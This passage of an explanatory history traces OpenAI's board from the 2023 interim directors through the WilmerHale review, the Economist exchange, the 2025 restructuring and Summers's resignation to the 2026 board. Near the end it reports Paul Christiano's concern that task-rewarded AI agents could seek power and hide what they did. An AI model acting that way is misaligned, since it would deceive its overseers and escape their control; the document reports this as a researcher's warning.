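Critics had been complaining about the board's make-up for days before it formally took office. MacLellan (2023), in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, found it too uniform, short of expertise and too small. Greg Lau, who advises boards at the recruitment firm RSR Partners, expected Summers and Taylor to "bring a sense of order" but wanted directors who really understood AI and the debate about its future. Patricia Lenkov, head of the recruitment firm Agility Executive Search, saw gaps in law, cybersecurity and experience outside the United States. She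 also thought three people were too few to guard against groupthink.

Some of their advice was hard to reconcile with the board's tasks. Lenkov wanted the directors to declare their "unequivocal support for Sam Altman" so that employees could get back to work. But the directors were about to oversee a review of why their predecessors had fired him, and they could hardly declare that support and still appear neutral. Her call for a succession plan was more useful, because the former board had gone through two interim chief executives in three days.

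The lack of diversity drew the most attention. Toner and McCauley had been the only women on the former board. Adamczyk and Abrams (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman is back at OpenAI. Where are the women?* that men now held every board seat and the top two executive jobs. They argued that people who build AI pass their biases on to it, so a more varied board might catch problems that a uniform one would miss. Earlier reports had named Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Marissa Mayer, the former chief executive of Yahoo, among the possible candidates. Musk replied to one of those reports that what mattered was having directors who "deeply understand AI and will stand up to Sam".

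The announcement of 29 November did not satisfy the critics. Kay Firth-Butterfield, former head of AI at the World Economic Forum, told VentureBeat that the three directors should choose a recruitment firm with diversity in mind and be open about their selection criteria. In December, Democratic members of Congress Emanuel Cleaver and Barbara Lee wrote to Altman and the board urging them to diversify quickly, as Thorbecke reported in *OpenAI's technology is upending our everyday lives*. Thorbecke also brought up Summers's 2005 remarks about women in science, which made him an awkward choice to recruit a diverse board. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that tracks harms from AI, warned that new members would need real decision-making power, not just a seat.

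OpenAI defended the board as only an "initial" one. Taylor told CNN that he, Summers and D'Angelo "strongly believe diversity is essential" and were committed to forming a diverse board, but the company gave no timeline. MacLellan accepted that more directors were probably coming, though she thought OpenAI had sent a damning message by not making diversity a priority from the start.

The promise to expand the board addressed complaints about its size and diversity reasonably well, provided the directors kept it. It did less to address complaints about expertise, because the initial board had to make important decisions before anyone else joined. By 8 December, the board had chosen the law firm to investigate Altman's firing.

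## The review of the firing, the rebuilt board, and Summers's departure

OpenAI (2023) reported that Taylor and Summers interviewed several leading law firms before choosing Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale to run the inquiry. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was not on the special committee. Taylor and Summers had played no part in the firing, but they owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding that the former board had been right would have been awkward for them too.

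WilmerHale's review of the firing took three months. OpenAI announced the outcome on 8 March 2024, along with new directors, new governance rules and Altman's return to the board.

### What WilmerHale found

WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, the former board's advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It examined the management and governance problems that people had raised with the former board, and others it identified itself. Toner and McCauley both took part in the review. The firm briefed Taylor and Summers several times on its progress and conclusions.

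OpenAI published a summary of the findings:

- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the former board led to the firing.
- The board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The directors thought that firing Altman would ease internal management problems, and did not expect it to destabilise the company.
- They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.
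- They were not reacting to worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure, how fast it was developing AI, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.
- They acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The criticism of the former board is mostly about procedure, and it is hard to dispute. Sutskever himself later called the process rushed.

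In the last finding, WilmerHale concluded that the directors could have kept Altman. This leaves open whether firing him was a good idea, because directors may dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust even when nothing forces them to.

The finding about the public statement is more favourable to the former board than it first appears, because WilmerHale accepted that the directors gave their real reasons when they wrote that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them. But OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether the accusation was true.

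Taylor and Summers recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. Taylor announced that the directors had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. The directors included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier. This was the directors' own judgement, and OpenAI did not attribute any such recommendation to WilmerHale.

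OpenAI published very little of the evidence. Its summary is a few paragraphs long. It names no witnesses, quotes no documents, does not mention Sutskever's 52-page memo, and gives no example of what had made the directors lose trust in Altman. The company described WilmerHale's briefings to the special committee but did not mention a written report.

A company may keep such an inquiry private for ordinary reasons, such as protecting employees who complained about their boss. But OpenAI could have kept those employees anonymous and still disclosed whether WilmerHale thought Altman had misled the directors. Because it did not disclose this, outsiders had to take Taylor's and Summers's word for how well the evidence supported their decision.

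### The rebuilt board

OpenAI (2024) introduced three new directors:

- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician and former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who had also led product development at the biotechnology company Genentech
- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony, who had once counselled President Clinton
- Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and a former head of the Facebook app

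Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann to Altman in their texts the previous November. This is weak evidence that Microsoft got her the seat, because she had run one of the world's largest charities and so was an obvious candidate for a nonprofit board.

The appointments addressed several of the complaints about the initial board. The board grew from three members to seven, three of them women, and Seligman brought the legal experience that one recruiter had found missing. Taylor had also promised to bring safety expertise onto the board, but none of the three women was known for work on AI safety.

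OpenAI called the appointments a first step. Later in 2024 it added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor whose research includes AI safety. The board then had nine members, the maximum that The Verge's source had predicted in November 2023. The initial board had kept its promise to expand, though it was slow to add safety expertise.

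Altman also got his seat back, while Brockman did not. Keeping both men off the board had been one of the few concessions the former directors won in the November settlement, and in Altman's case it lasted just over three months. The board's main problem in 2023 had been supervising Altman, and he now shared responsibility for that, although chief executives commonly sit on their own boards and one vote in seven is far from control.

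Summers's position changed as well. On the larger board he was much less likely to have the deciding vote that had worried Smith.

### The new rules and committees

OpenAI announced four governance changes in March 2024:

- a new set of corporate governance guidelines
- a stronger conflict of interest policy
- an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors
- additional board committees, including one on "Mission & Strategy"

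The hotline was probably the most useful of these measures. Much of the former board's information about Altman had reached it informally, and a formal channel could have made such complaints easier to raise and check. But OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would read the reports or whether they would go straight to the directors.

It also gave no details of the guidelines or the conflict policy. Nothing in it clearly required the chief executive to tell the board about major product launches, and nothing required the directors to consult anyone before firing him. The crisis had exposed these two weaknesses in how the board supervised Altman and how it used its power.

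On 28 May 2024, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee as it began training its next model. Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's research on controlling future AI systems, had recently resigned, accusing it of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) listed the directors on the committee as Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman. They had 90 days to evaluate and develop OpenAI's safeguards before making recommendations to the full board. Fortune noted that Altman's role might draw scrutiny, given Leike's criticisms.

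Summers was not on the Safety and Security Committee, which made sense given his background. He would have dealt with its recommendations mainly as a member of the full board. These announcements list him only on the special committee, but OpenAI did not name the members of the Mission & Strategy committee in its March announcement.

### The exchange in The Economist

Two days before OpenAI announced the safety committee, Toner and McCauley published an article in The Economist defending their decision to fire Altman. They wrote that his behaviour had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". Executives had complained to them of "a toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024).

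Toner and McCauley argued more broadly that OpenAI's attempt to govern itself had failed. A nonprofit board was supposed to keep the business faithful to its mission, but the directors had been unable to enforce their decision to fire Altman. Toner and McCauley thought that his return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff were bad signs for the company, and they wanted governments to regulate AI companies. They also objected that OpenAI had neither explained how the WilmerHale review led to its conclusion nor shared the report with employees or the public.

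Taylor and Summers replied in the magazine on 30 May. They rejected the two women's account and wrote that WilmerHale's findings ruled out the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" had made it necessary to replace Altman. They added that in six months of "nearly daily contact with the company" they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*).

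Much of this did not address Toner and McCauley's accusation that Altman had not been honest with the former board. WilmerHale ruled out concerns about OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but that list does not include what Altman told his own directors. The firm also accepted that the board's public statement, which was about candour, gave the real reasons for firing him.

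Taylor and Summers also overstated the finding on safety. WilmerHale had ruled out concerns about "product safety or security" as a cause of the firing. Toner and McCauley questioned whether the board could check the company's safety procedures, and directors can worry about that without believing any particular product is dangerous. In a podcast that week, Toner accused Altman of lying to the board about safety precautions, among other things.

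The new directors' experience of Altman is fairly weak evidence too. For the first half of those six months, Taylor and Summers were overseeing an inquiry into his conduct, so he had a strong reason to be open with them. Directors also have trouble knowing what a chief executive hasn't told them. Even if Altman had told them everything since November, he could have misled the previous board.

Toner had also said that the former board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Taylor and Summers did not deny that the board hadn't been told, but replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This makes the failure to tell the board look more like carelessness than concealment, but Toner had offered the launch as one example of a longer pattern.

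The reply is more convincing as a defence of keeping Altman in 2024. The directors had to decide whether he should run OpenAI from then on, and his recent conduct was relevant to that. They had also heard evidence from WilmerHale that the public had not. The firm concluded that his conduct did not require his removal, which would be surprising if it had found clear proof that he lied to the former board about something important. But it might have found misleading statements and considered them minor, or been unable to decide between conflicting accounts, and OpenAI's summary is too short to tell.

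In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was unsure whether Taylor and Summers had written their reply in good faith. But he thought the former directors had acted in good faith, because they gave up their seats and restored Altman once it became clear that OpenAI might otherwise collapse.

The two sides did agree that AI needs effective regulation. Taylor and Summers mentioned OpenAI's talks with governments, and Summers had already defended government's role in his call with Harvard alumni. Toner and McCauley wanted regulation because they thought boards like his could not do the job alone, which was a less comfortable argument for him.

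In the reply, Summers and Taylor also said their first step had been to commission an outside review, and that they had carefully considered what Toner and McCauley told the reviewers. They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined "rather than moving forward".

### The restructuring and the resignation

Summers was still a director when OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, remained the parent of the business, which became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), the chairman wrote that the change had made it possible for the Foundation to "access significant resources", which it was starting to use.

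This was the largest change to OpenAI's governance during Summers's time on the board. It kept the nonprofit in control of the business but replaced the capped-profit arrangement with a more conventional company. The new structure preserved part of what Summers had praised in 2023, but without the profit cap it relied more on the directors' willingness to put the mission first.

Summers resigned from the board on 19 November 2025, as he withdrew from public roles after US lawmakers released his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*). He said he was grateful to have served and excited about the company's potential. The board said it respected his decision and appreciated his contributions.

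### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, took his case to a jury in Oakland, California, in 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

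OpenAI won Elon Musk's lawsuit because of a three-year statute of limitations. Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The verdict did not vindicate OpenAI's governance, and it did not settle whether Altman had been honest with the former board or how much influence Microsoft had over the choice of new directors.

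### The board in 2026

At the end of March 2026, the Foundation had eight directors, according to an OpenAI list quoted in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. Taylor and D'Angelo remained from the initial board. The others were Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Kolter, Nakasone and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor. Simo was no longer a director.

In July two bankers joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group: David Vélez, the founder and chief executive of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took the appointments as the clearest sign yet from OpenAI's governance that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in 2027.

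By then Taylor chaired both boards. He had planned early on to step away after the transition, but he stayed longer than Summers. Having the same people on both boards makes it easier for the Foundation to follow the business, but it also makes the Foundation a weaker check, because some of its directors have to supervise decisions they helped make at the company.

In September 2026, almost three years after Summers joined, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter now chaired. The committee oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the business. Christiano's appointment answered the old complaint about safety expertise better than any other. He is an alignment researcher, who works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He once led that work at OpenAI and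 later worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department.

Christiano was much more worried about AI than Summers had been in public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, though he stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He thought AI might soon automate AI research, causing capabilities to improve very quickly. He also feared that current training methods, which reward AI agents for success at tasks, could lead them to seek power and hide what they had done.

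He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wanted developers to strengthen their safeguards, slow down where necessary and share evidence about the dangers. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

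Christiano can vote on the Foundation's board but is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, where Vélez and Vince are full directors. His influence over the business therefore depends largely on the Safety and Security Committee.
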